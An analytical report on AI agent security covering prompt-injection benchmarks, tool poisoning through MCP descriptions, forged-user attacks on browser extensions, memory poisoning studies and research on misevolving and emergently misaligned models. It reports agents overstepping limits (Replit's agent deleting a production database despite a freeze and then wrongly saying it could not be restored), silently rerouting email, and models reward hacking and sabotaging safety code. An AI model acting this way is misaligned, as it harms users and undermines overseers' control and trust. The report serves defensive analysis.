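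For most of the other models in Anthropic's comparison, the attack success rate after 15 tries was between 24% and 53%. Both companies have improved quickly. GPT-6 Astra's rate is about two thirds lower than its predecessor's, and Fable 5.1's is more than four fifths lower than Fable 5's. Comparisons between the companies are rougher. OpenAI counted 1,810 attacks and Anthropic 1,804, from overlapping rounds of the competition. But OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left its injection filters off, so this difference doesn't explain Claude's lead.

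Anthropic reports five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, so few that chance alone could have halved or doubled the rate. The rate also partly reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a misuse filter passed the request to it in 23% of the runs. In coding tasks this happened about half the time. Opus 4.8 was no easier to hijack, with one success in 1,653 runs, and Anthropic's customers get the same substitution.

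Whether the attacks were written for the model being tested matters more. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they target, so those models do worse on the benchmark afterwards. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 therefore measures how well it resists attacks written for other models. Since attacks on weaker models tend not to work on stronger ones, the benchmark probably overstates the robustness of the most robust model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also appeared robust against other people's attacks, but it did worse against those CAISI wrote for it.

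Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 tries, and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, their rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, but it had also changed how it handled the misuse filters, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase. Comparing Opus 5's old score with a rival's new one would be misleading.

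OpenAI's tests give a much lower figure for Astra than Gray Swan's. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% for direct attacks. For Astra, OpenAI puts the indirect rate at 0.21%. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent tries would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI's test relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses to train its models. A model trained against GPT-Red should resist its attacks better than unfamiliar ones, so the Gray Swan figure is safer for planning.

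Success rates still vary widely with the type of work. For Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded within 15 tries in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0% in tool use. The tool-use result is reassuring for the office assistant, which works mostly through tools. It will no longer apply if the firm later lets the assistant click through the bank's website because the bank offers no other connection.

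Some of the lowest success rates are for attacks on browser agents. The Decoder also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and its headline suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, no successes in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. In Anthropic's September tests, the testers also developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then tried them on newer ones. Zero successes under those conditions is good evidence that the old attacks have stopped working, but much weaker evidence that new ones would fail.

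Safeguards outside the model reduce the rates further, though how much depends on how persistent the attacker is. In the computer-use tests of Opus 4.6, they lowered the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic's newer products combine a filter on incoming text with a check on outgoing actions, and an attacker has to get past both. If each misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But their mistakes may not be independent, because an attack that resembles ordinary business closely enough to pass the first check may pass the second for the same reason.

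Both companies have since released successors. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, a few days after Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's next models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The September figures don't apply to these models, since a new version can be better or worse than the last.

Gray Swan's competitions are moving closer to testing the products people use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published for its model Beam, the rounds on indirect injection continued until August 2026. A three-week contest with large prizes followed, in which people attack models inside the harnesses that companies sell. This tests the model and harness together, as customers buy them. Reflection is sponsoring the contest with other developers and has entered Beam.

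### From test rates to real losses

These percentages measure how often attacks succeed in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in a working product, as TechRepublic notes about OpenAI's results. To estimate its likely losses, a firm would also need to know how many hostile messages reach its agent and how much each successful attack would cost.

The number of hostile messages can matter more than the success rate. Suppose the office assistant reads 20,000 outside messages a year, and one in 10,000 contains an attack that works 1% of the time. The firm can expect one hijacking in fifty years. Now suppose a dishonest supplier sends the firm 100 different attacks, each with the same 1% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

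Public incidents provide only a rough check on such estimates, because they are different kinds of events. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations without known victims, while Alibaba Cloud's request was a real attempt aimed at working agents, though none is known to have obeyed it. Proving a loss requires showing that an agent read the text, acted on it and did damage that it would not otherwise have done.

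An instruction on a web page does nothing until an agent reads and obeys it, so counts of hostile text overstate the harm. Proven losses are probably an undercount, because an employee whose assistant leaked data through an attack like EchoLeak would have had no reason to report anything.

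## How do an agent's own tools become a means of harm?

A hijacked agent can only do what its tools allow, so the damage depends on the tools as much as on the attack. Few of these tools are dangerous in themselves. An agent that works as an office assistant, for example, has to read mail and pay bills, and an attacker can make it use the same functions and credentials to send money to a thief. Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed.

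### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the debugging file. The customer did not have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills with debugging output.

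Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write users' notes in the system directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files there were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler got its extra permission. As Hardy saw it, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and its user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

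Tymshare first let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

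Like the compiler, an agent that holds its user's credentials can be made to use them for someone else. The office assistant's authority comes from the firm, but its requests come from the manager, from staff without payment rights and, through indirect injection, from anyone who can send an email. The harness uses the same credentials for a tool call whoever prompted it, so the bank sees a valid payment from the firm. The problem is also harder to fix in the assistant than in the compiler. The compiler used separate parts of its code to write its statistics and its users' notes, so a programmer could have marked which authority each part should use, but an agent has no separate code for handling a stranger's request.

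*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by the security vendor Semgrep, argues for using capabilities with agents. They would help most with narrow tasks. For example, an assistant asked to summarise the mail could receive a capability to read the inbox but not one to make payments. But if the manager asks it to pay this week's bills, it needs the capability to make payments, and an email could still influence which account receives the money.

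An agent's tools can lead to harm in three ways. An attacker can hijack the agent and use its legitimate tools, a tool or its description can itself be malicious, or the agent can misuse a legitimate tool without being attacked. OWASP's list of agent risks, summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), groups these risks slightly differently. It lists poisoned inputs, excessive permissions and ambiguous prompts as causes of tool misuse, and puts compromised tools in a separate supply-chain category.

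### A hijacked agent with sound tools

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers add to their editor. In July 2025, an attacker obtained an overly broad access token and used it to add code to the assistant's public repository. Amazon then released this code in version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the addition contained instructions for the agent to wipe the user's computer. The hacker said the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater".

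The attacker wanted to use tools that worked as intended. A coding agent has to delete files and run commands, and programmers expect it to. Ordinary malware needs its own code for finding and destroying files, but this attacker could leave most of that work to the agent.

AWS found that the attack failed because a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released a clean version. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations, but that figure covers the extension's whole history, not just the flawed version.

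The instruction reached users in a vendor update, so a filter on emails and web pages would not have checked it. The weak point was a permission in Amazon's build system, an old kind of fault with well-known fixes.

A vulnerability reported in July 2026 let an outsider extract data from private GitHub repositories without any access to the vendor. GitHub hosts programmers' code in public and private repositories, and its Agentic Workflows feature lets an AI agent handle routine work on them. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) explains that the security company Noma found the attack required only posting one issue, a message normally used for reporting problems, in a public repository. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes Noma's test, in which the issue looked like a request from a sales executive and included a question about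 a file in a private repository. The agent looked up the file and posted its contents in public. GitHub had safeguards against this, but a small change in wording got past them.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, so the finding doesn't apply to every organisation that uses the feature. The leak requires an agent that can read messages from strangers, access private code and post in public. An administrator could easily grant all three permissions without noticing the danger, because there is a good reason for each.

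### Tools that carry instructions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI applications to other software. A company that wants agents to use its service can provide an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The harness requests a list of tools from each server, with each tool's name, the inputs it takes and a plain-language description of what it does. The harness then adds this list to the model's input, because the model otherwise has no information about which tools it can call.

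An attacker can use a tool's description to reach the agent, because whoever controls the server writes the description and the model reads all of it, while the user often sees only a simplified version. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions in these descriptions. Invariant, which sells security software for agents, tested this on the coding agent Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read files containing secret keys and pass them to the server along with the numbers.

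A hostile description can also affect how the agent uses other companies' tools. Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and to a hostile one. When a user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker instead. The email tool worked correctly, and the agent did not tell the user that it had changed the recipient.

Six days later, Invariant published a more elaborate demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent had access to a user's WhatsApp messages through a trusted server and was also connected to a second server, whose only tool offered a random fact of the day. That tool's description caused the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp. The agent never had to call the fact tool. Running the hostile server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the server only needed to supply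 text. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent could read the messages as the user could.

The user had approved the fact tool when its description was harmless. The server switched to the hostile description the second time it started, and the harness didn't notify the user. Invariant calls this a "rug pull". The user also had to confirm each outgoing message, but the confirmation box did not make the full contents obvious.

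Invariant Labs recommends that the harness store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user approves it, and check for changes before using the tool. This would have caught the switch, but it would not catch a description that was malicious from the start, or a server that kept the same description but started doing something else with the data it received.

In another experiment, Invariant Labs used no hostile server and put the instructions in a WhatsApp message to the user. The agent gave away the user's contacts only after the researchers adapted the original text. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because of training on the instruction hierarchy. If so, people who provide a tool have more influence over an agent than people who send it a message, and the firm should choose the office assistant's MCP servers as carefully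 as it chooses who may give the assistant orders. Invariant gives no success rates, and models have improved since 2025, so the experiments don't show how often such an attack would work now.

### An unattacked agent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on the social network X that the agent had deleted the production database, although he had told it to make no changes. This live database held real records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then said that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

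Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases so that an agent working on a new version couldn't reach live data. Masad also said Replit was working on a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without the agent carrying them out.

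The database worked correctly, but Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction in the model's input. The agent still had credentials that let it delete the database, so the data was safe only as long as the model followed the instruction. Separate databases enforce the limit outside the model. A filter for injected instructions would have made no difference, because nobody had planted any for the agent to read.

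The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this. That explanation is poor evidence about the cause, because a model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one whether or not it describes what happened.

### Harmless calls that add up

Access controls usually judge one request at a time, but an agent can do harm through a series of requests that are each acceptable. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a May 2025 attack on agents that used GitHub's official MCP server. The agent read an issue in a public repository, looked at the owner's private repositories and proposed an addition to a public one. Programmers have good reasons to let an agent do each of these things, but hostile instructions in the issue led the agent to combine them in a way that published private information.

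Testing each tool separately won't find harmful chains of tool calls, and there are too many to test them all. An agent with 20 tools can call two different tools in 380 possible orders and three in 6,840, before counting different inputs. The inputs matter too. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts research from the security firm Trail of Bits on coding agents that ran certain commands without asking because the commands' names were on a safe list, and didn't check the rest of the command.

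The "lethal trifecta" that EchoLeak exploited is the combination of untrusted content, access to private data and an outgoing channel. Checking for it helps to find dangerous combinations of tools without listing every chain. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three at once. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read private data and send it to the attacker through the outgoing channel. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft.

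The office assistant's tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search shared files | Yes | If staff save attachments there | No |
| Read its own notes | Yes | If a note is based on an email | No |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes |
| Make a payment | No | No | Yes, in the payment reference |
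| Open a web page | No | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |

None of these tools has all three properties of the trifecta, but the inbox combined with any one of the last three does. The payment reference is easy to overlook, but it is a short text that the recipient of the money can read, and it has room for a password. If the firm lets the assistant draft emails but requires a person to send them, data can still leave through the other two tools. The firm should also check the program that displays the assistant's answers, since data left that way in EchoLeak.

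Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the reported cases, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. Vendors can do that in their own products, but MCP encourages customers to combine tools from different sources, and a vendor can't fix a vulnerability that exists only because a customer added someone else's tool.

Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. That is no longer true of the most robust models, which resist most known attacks. The trifecta is still useful for working out what an attacker could steal if an attack succeeded. Willison's advice to avoid the combination is harder to follow, because an assistant that answers customers' mail needs all three properties.

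The trifecta also covers only data theft. To cause a false payment, an attacker needs hostile text and a payment tool, but no private data has to leave the firm. The instructions planted in Amazon Q were meant to destroy files, and Replit's agent deleted a database without any hostile text. Meta's later Rule of Two also accounts for an agent's ability to change things.

### Software that decides who the user is

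A model can prioritize its user's instructions only if the harness, which is ordinary software, correctly identifies the user. If the harness mistakes an attacker for the user, the attacker can give the model instructions without disguising them.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and click on web pages, using accounts the user is signed in to. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX reported that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude instructions. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude's extension accepted messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which program on the page had sent them. Anthropic then limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks.

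In July, Manifold Security reported that other extensions could still start those tasks. Claude's extension treated a click on the website as the user's decision without checking that a person had clicked. Three of the tasks involved reading the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the earlier fix had restricted the requests but not who could make them.

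By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. The fault was in the extension, so the choice of Claude model made no difference. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) says that any extension could exploit the fault, but The Hacker News, which examined the code, reports that only extensions that could run a script on claude.ai could do so.

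Manifold reported the problem to Anthropic in May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the earlier report already covered the underlying problem, which Anthropic said "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold also warned that the extension could start in a mode that skipped approval. Anthropic replied that only the extension itself could select this mode, for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. This fairly describes the current risk, since Manifold found no way for an outsider to select the mode directly, but another flaw could make that possible. Manifold found the code for both problems unchanged in early July, and Anthropic had not responded publicly by 14 July.

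Anthropic released the extension more widely in August. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* does not mention Manifold's findings, but describes a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match. With this and other safeguards on, prompt injection attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Claude Opus 5. Those results are good evidence of protection against hostile web pages, but weaker evidence of protection against forged clicks. If the software accepts a forged click as the user's request, the classifier will find that Claude's actions match the task the attacker chose and won't block them.

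Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude on a computer, had a similar problem. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test by Forever Security in which a browser extension posed as the user and got Claude to install software. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the software, but went ahead after another message that appeared to come from the user. Training a model to rank the user above web pages doesn't prevent this, because the model treats the attacker's message as the user's. The extension could also approve Claude's requests for approval itself, because they appeared on a page it controlled.

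The researchers say that Anthropic accepted their report as valid in May, closed it as a duplicate of a problem the company had already found, and told them in October that it would retire Dispatch. They reported no real attacks. They also say that two other Claude features have the same weakness, but have not yet published a test of either.

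## What changes when an agent remembers, learns or alters itself?

A hijacking often ends when the task does, because the harness discards the text that caused it. But many agents save information for later tasks. The office assistant might save a note about a supplier, or write down a procedure that worked to repeat next month. It then starts the next task slightly different from the agent the firm tested, and an attacker who has influenced what it saved can affect later tasks without attacking again.

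### Where an agent keeps its changes

Anything that changes an agent's behaviour must be in its current context, long-term memory, skill and configuration files, or weights. A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file, that the agent can load for a later task.

| Place | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context (the text the model reads during a task) | The developer, the user, tools, and anyone whose content the agent reads | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
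| Long-term memory | The agent or a separate memory program, and through them anyone whose text they process | Until someone deletes the entry | Delete the entry and anything the agent derived from it |
| Skill and configuration files | The agent, the user, and people who publish skills | Until someone edits or removes the file | Restore an earlier version |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone who trains an open model further | Until somebody changes the model | Go back to the old weights, or retrain |

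Deployed agents change mostly through memory and skills. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent as a harness and a model with fixed weights, plus memories and skills that are stored outside both and that the agent can read and rewrite.

Telling an agent what it did wrong may change only the current context and leave its stored memory as it was. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, planted a rule in agents' memories that favoured a risky tool over a safe one for the same job. With the rule in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in at least 97% of tasks. They never did so when their memory was empty or held only harmless entries. In a further test, the user corrected the agent, but the unwanted behaviour came back in every trial because the rule was still in memory.

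*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that controls that block a harmful action usually leave the memory that led to it in place. Deleting that memory may not be enough, since the agent may already have copied its contents into a plan, a workflow or a shared file.

Deng and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a small core program that manages its lasting memory, plans tasks and runs tools. Users can extend it by installing skills and plugins that other people wrote. In one demonstration, a malicious skill silently replaced a legitimate function, so an ordinary request produced output the attacker had chosen. In another, the researchers planted a made-up policy in OpenClaw's memory, which caused it to refuse harmless requests in later sessions.

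These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks work. Deng and colleagues also cite an audit that found security flaws in about 26% of community-written agent skills. Most of those flaws may be honest mistakes, but OpenClaw's settings let users turn off the sandbox and plugin signature checks, and doing so makes a bad skill more dangerous.

### Why an old test says little about a changed agent

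Let s(t) be the agent's state at time t, including its weights, harness, memory and skills. After each task the agent may update this state using what it did and the feedback it received:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), actions, feedback)

A tester can run the agent in its current state, s(t), as often as they like. But the next state, s(t+1), also depends on a task that hasn't happened yet, so the test result applies to the next state only if the tester has some reason to think the update won't affect safety. Better performance isn't such a reason. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that evidence of capability is evidence of safety only if the evaluation also measures safety.

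Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a team that tested the agent at round 50 would have approved it. The logs showed that, some time after round 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

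When the same researchers had two small models update their own weights over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Regular retests would catch such a decline early, but an agent with a memory can change the day after a test.

### Planting and recall

Memory poisoning has two stages. First the attacker plants a false entry, and later an ordinary task causes the agent to recall it and act on it. Many memory systems search by similarity. They turn the stored entries and the new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and give the model the closest matches. An attacker therefore wants an entry that resembles requests the user is likely to make. The overall chance of success is

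P(planted) × P(retrieved, if planted) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

Early attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant entries by making requests. The paper's attack, MINJA, works on agents that save past requests along with their own reasoning and use them as examples. In a medical agent, for instance, the attacker's requests lead the agent to reason that one patient's data is now under another patient's name. The agent saves this reasoning, retrieves it when somebody asks about the first patient, and may return the wrong prescription. Across shopping, medical and question-answering agents, planting succeeded 98.2% of the time on average, and the full attack succeeded 76.8% of the time.

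MINJA works only if several users share the agent's memory. Dong and colleagues say such sharing is common, and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. But that setting covers the collection of training data and doesn't let one user's assistant search another user's memories. The office assistant would be exposed to MINJA if all thirty employees shared its notes.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted entries through a document instead, so the attacker didn't have to be a user. The document contained false records of past successes, such as tasks completed by skipping the usual checks. According to Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), about ten planted records out of 110 made up roughly 48% of what the agent retrieved. This figure measures retrieval rather than harm. The attack also requires an agent that runs code it finds in documents, and an attacker who can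 get code run could do plenty of damage without altering the agent's memory.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) dropped that requirement and measured each part of the attack separately. The researchers hid instructions in ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. In 200 of the 700 test cases, the false memory concerned an agent's actions, such as where to upload files. The model wrote its own memories in some tests, and a separate program wrote them in others. The researchers then started new sessions without the document, using a simulated environment built with OpenClaw for the action memories.

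The table gives their results for action memories. The last two columns are for later requests on a related topic.

| Model | Planted when the model writes memories | Planted when a separate program does | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
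| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |

With a separate program writing the memories, the formula gives a success rate of about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for DeepSeek. Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end success rates from 3% to 66%. Nearly all of this variation comes from how often the false memory was planted. Once it was in place, even Claude acted on it most of the time. When the later request was about something else, the agents rarely retrieved the memory, and the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time.

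The setup matters as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in a setup like Claude's or Gemini's, which used different memory tools and presented documents differently. Claude stayed fairly robust to action memories even in more permissive setups, so its training probably helps too.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked, this result shows that the problem exists in real products but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

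An instruction not to form memories from outside documents helps some models more than others. One carefully tuned version reduced the rate of planted false preferences and beliefs to 6.2% for Kimi, but the rate rose back to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the instruction.

A false memory can also change which tool an agent uses. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three false records to a memory of 300 genuine ones. The records read like a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy, and all favoured a drastic tool, such as one that shuts down a server, over a safer one that looks for the fault first. The agents picked the drastic tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In one test, the mixed set succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for three records of the same kind, presumably because the mixed records looked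 like independent evidence.

Both tools were legitimate, so checking them or their descriptions would have found nothing wrong. Adding genuine records weakened the attack, but it still succeeded 43.1% of the time when the memory had grown to 2,000 records. Zhang and colleagues tested only single decisions by models that are now old, and in the main experiment they wrote the attack records directly into the memory. When they planted the records through conversation instead, the success rate fell by about ten percentage points on average.

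Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft investigation that found 31 companies in 14 industries poisoning the memories of AI assistants used by the public over a 60-day period. This suggests that the typical attacker may be a marketing department rather than a thief, though the count doesn't measure how many people got worse advice as a result.

### When the model gets the blame

Suppose the office assistant starts putting customers' account numbers in its monthly reports because of a false policy in its memory. The firm would probably suspect the model, and might rewrite its instructions or switch to a competitor's model. The new model would read the same policy and might make the same mistake.

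Ahad and colleagues call this the "misattribution gap". They built a system in which three agents produce reports using a shared store of documents, then added documents that looked like compliance policies but contained instructions to include prohibited identifiers. The system's safety filters did not detect these documents. An automated method for tracing agent failures attributed all 64 cases of confirmed harm to the model.

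The researchers also offer a proof that any logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could have come from a badly trained agent with a clean memory. So nobody can tell the two apart by behaviour alone, and if the memory is poisoned, retraining the model leaves the cause in place.

In practice an investigator usually has more evidence. In 59 of 65 cases, the agents cited the planted document in their reasoning as the authority for what they did. Anyone who read the reasoning and looked up the document would have had a strong lead. The result of 64 out of 64 also comes from a single tracing method. A different test that Ahad and colleagues designed identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases, with no false alarms.

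When responding to an incident, a team should copy the agent's memory before changing anything, then repeat the task several times with the same model and an empty memory. If the problem disappears, the memory is the likely cause. Retraining first wastes time and money. Wiping the memory first may stop the harm, but it destroys the evidence of who planted a harmful entry and what else it affected.

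### Agents that get worse without an attacker

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's own attempts to improve. They studied agents that updated their model, memory, tools or workflow. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) still treats these as the four usual categories.

The clearest result concerns memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learnt. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

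In the workflow experiment, an automated search for a better way to organise coding tasks selected a method that writes three answers and combines them. With this method, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured the most detailed answer, so when the request was for a malicious program, it could choose a working version over a simulation.

For tools, the researchers had agents based on eight models build a tool for one task and reuse it in a riskier one. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the riskier tasks unsafely. One agent made a tool to remove personal details from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in the age and postcode that could identify a patient. The failures are partly due to insecure programming, since the tool was flawed from the start in 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. A separate experiment with tools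 from the internet counts as an attack, because the researchers had deliberately made the code malicious.

Models trained on data they generated also became less safe, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. A computer-use agent that planned its own training stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

Harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories from harmless tasks only, without changing their weights. All seven models they tested then carried out more harmful requests. On one browser test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

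A longer input can itself affect a model, so in a second experiment the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% with the memories, so the content of the memories must have made the difference. Zhao and colleagues think this is because successful experience shows an agent how to finish tasks but contains few examples of when to refuse. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

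Some of the increase occurred only because the agent became more competent. In a minority of the cases the researchers examined, the memories mainly helped the agent get the format right, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. The researchers studied agents that save skills, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, all running on the same model. The agents did a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, then started a new session with only harmless tasks, carrying over nothing but their saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. But when the agents had learnt from harmless tasks alone, average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

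Zhao and colleagues counted how often an agent obeyed a harmful request, while Mao and colleagues counted how often it did harm when given an innocent one. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience mainly makes an agent more willing to help with something it should refuse, and that an agent usually starts causing harm in ordinary work only after it has done something harmful. One harmful episode may be enough, since the first three malicious tasks accounted for most of the increase in harm.

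For example, an employee might persuade an office's AI assistant to skip a payment check once. If the assistant saves the whole job as its standard procedure, it will also skip the check when a colleague later asks it to pay the bills. An agent can also misremember something. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a test of whether false memories of receiving permission lead agents to act without it.

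Feedback from users can make this worse, because people tend to reward whatever saves them time. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who praised shortcuts and complained about caution. On tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 73.5% to 94.0% over three rounds with this feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. The memories contained misleading entries from the start, which is probably why the rates were high in the first round.

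*TAME* (2026) found that even as an agent's abilities improved during harmless tasks, its trustworthiness fell in some areas and only fluctuated in others, so decline isn't inevitable.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Changing a model's weights to teach it one narrow behaviour can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

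In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the broad change did not appear. This suggests that in the main experiment the model learnt something about what kind of assistant would secretly sabotage its user, as well as how to write bad code.

Betley and colleagues deliberately used bad training data. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether ordinary training could have a similar effect. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learnt to cheat, and at about the same point it got worse on every misalignment measure they used. When they asked it to work on code for safety research,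 it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

Safety training on chat-like conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misalignment remained in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. As in the result with the security class, the same act had a different effect when it wasn't a betrayal. The study doesn't show that normal training produces such models, because the researchers taught this one about the cheats in advance.

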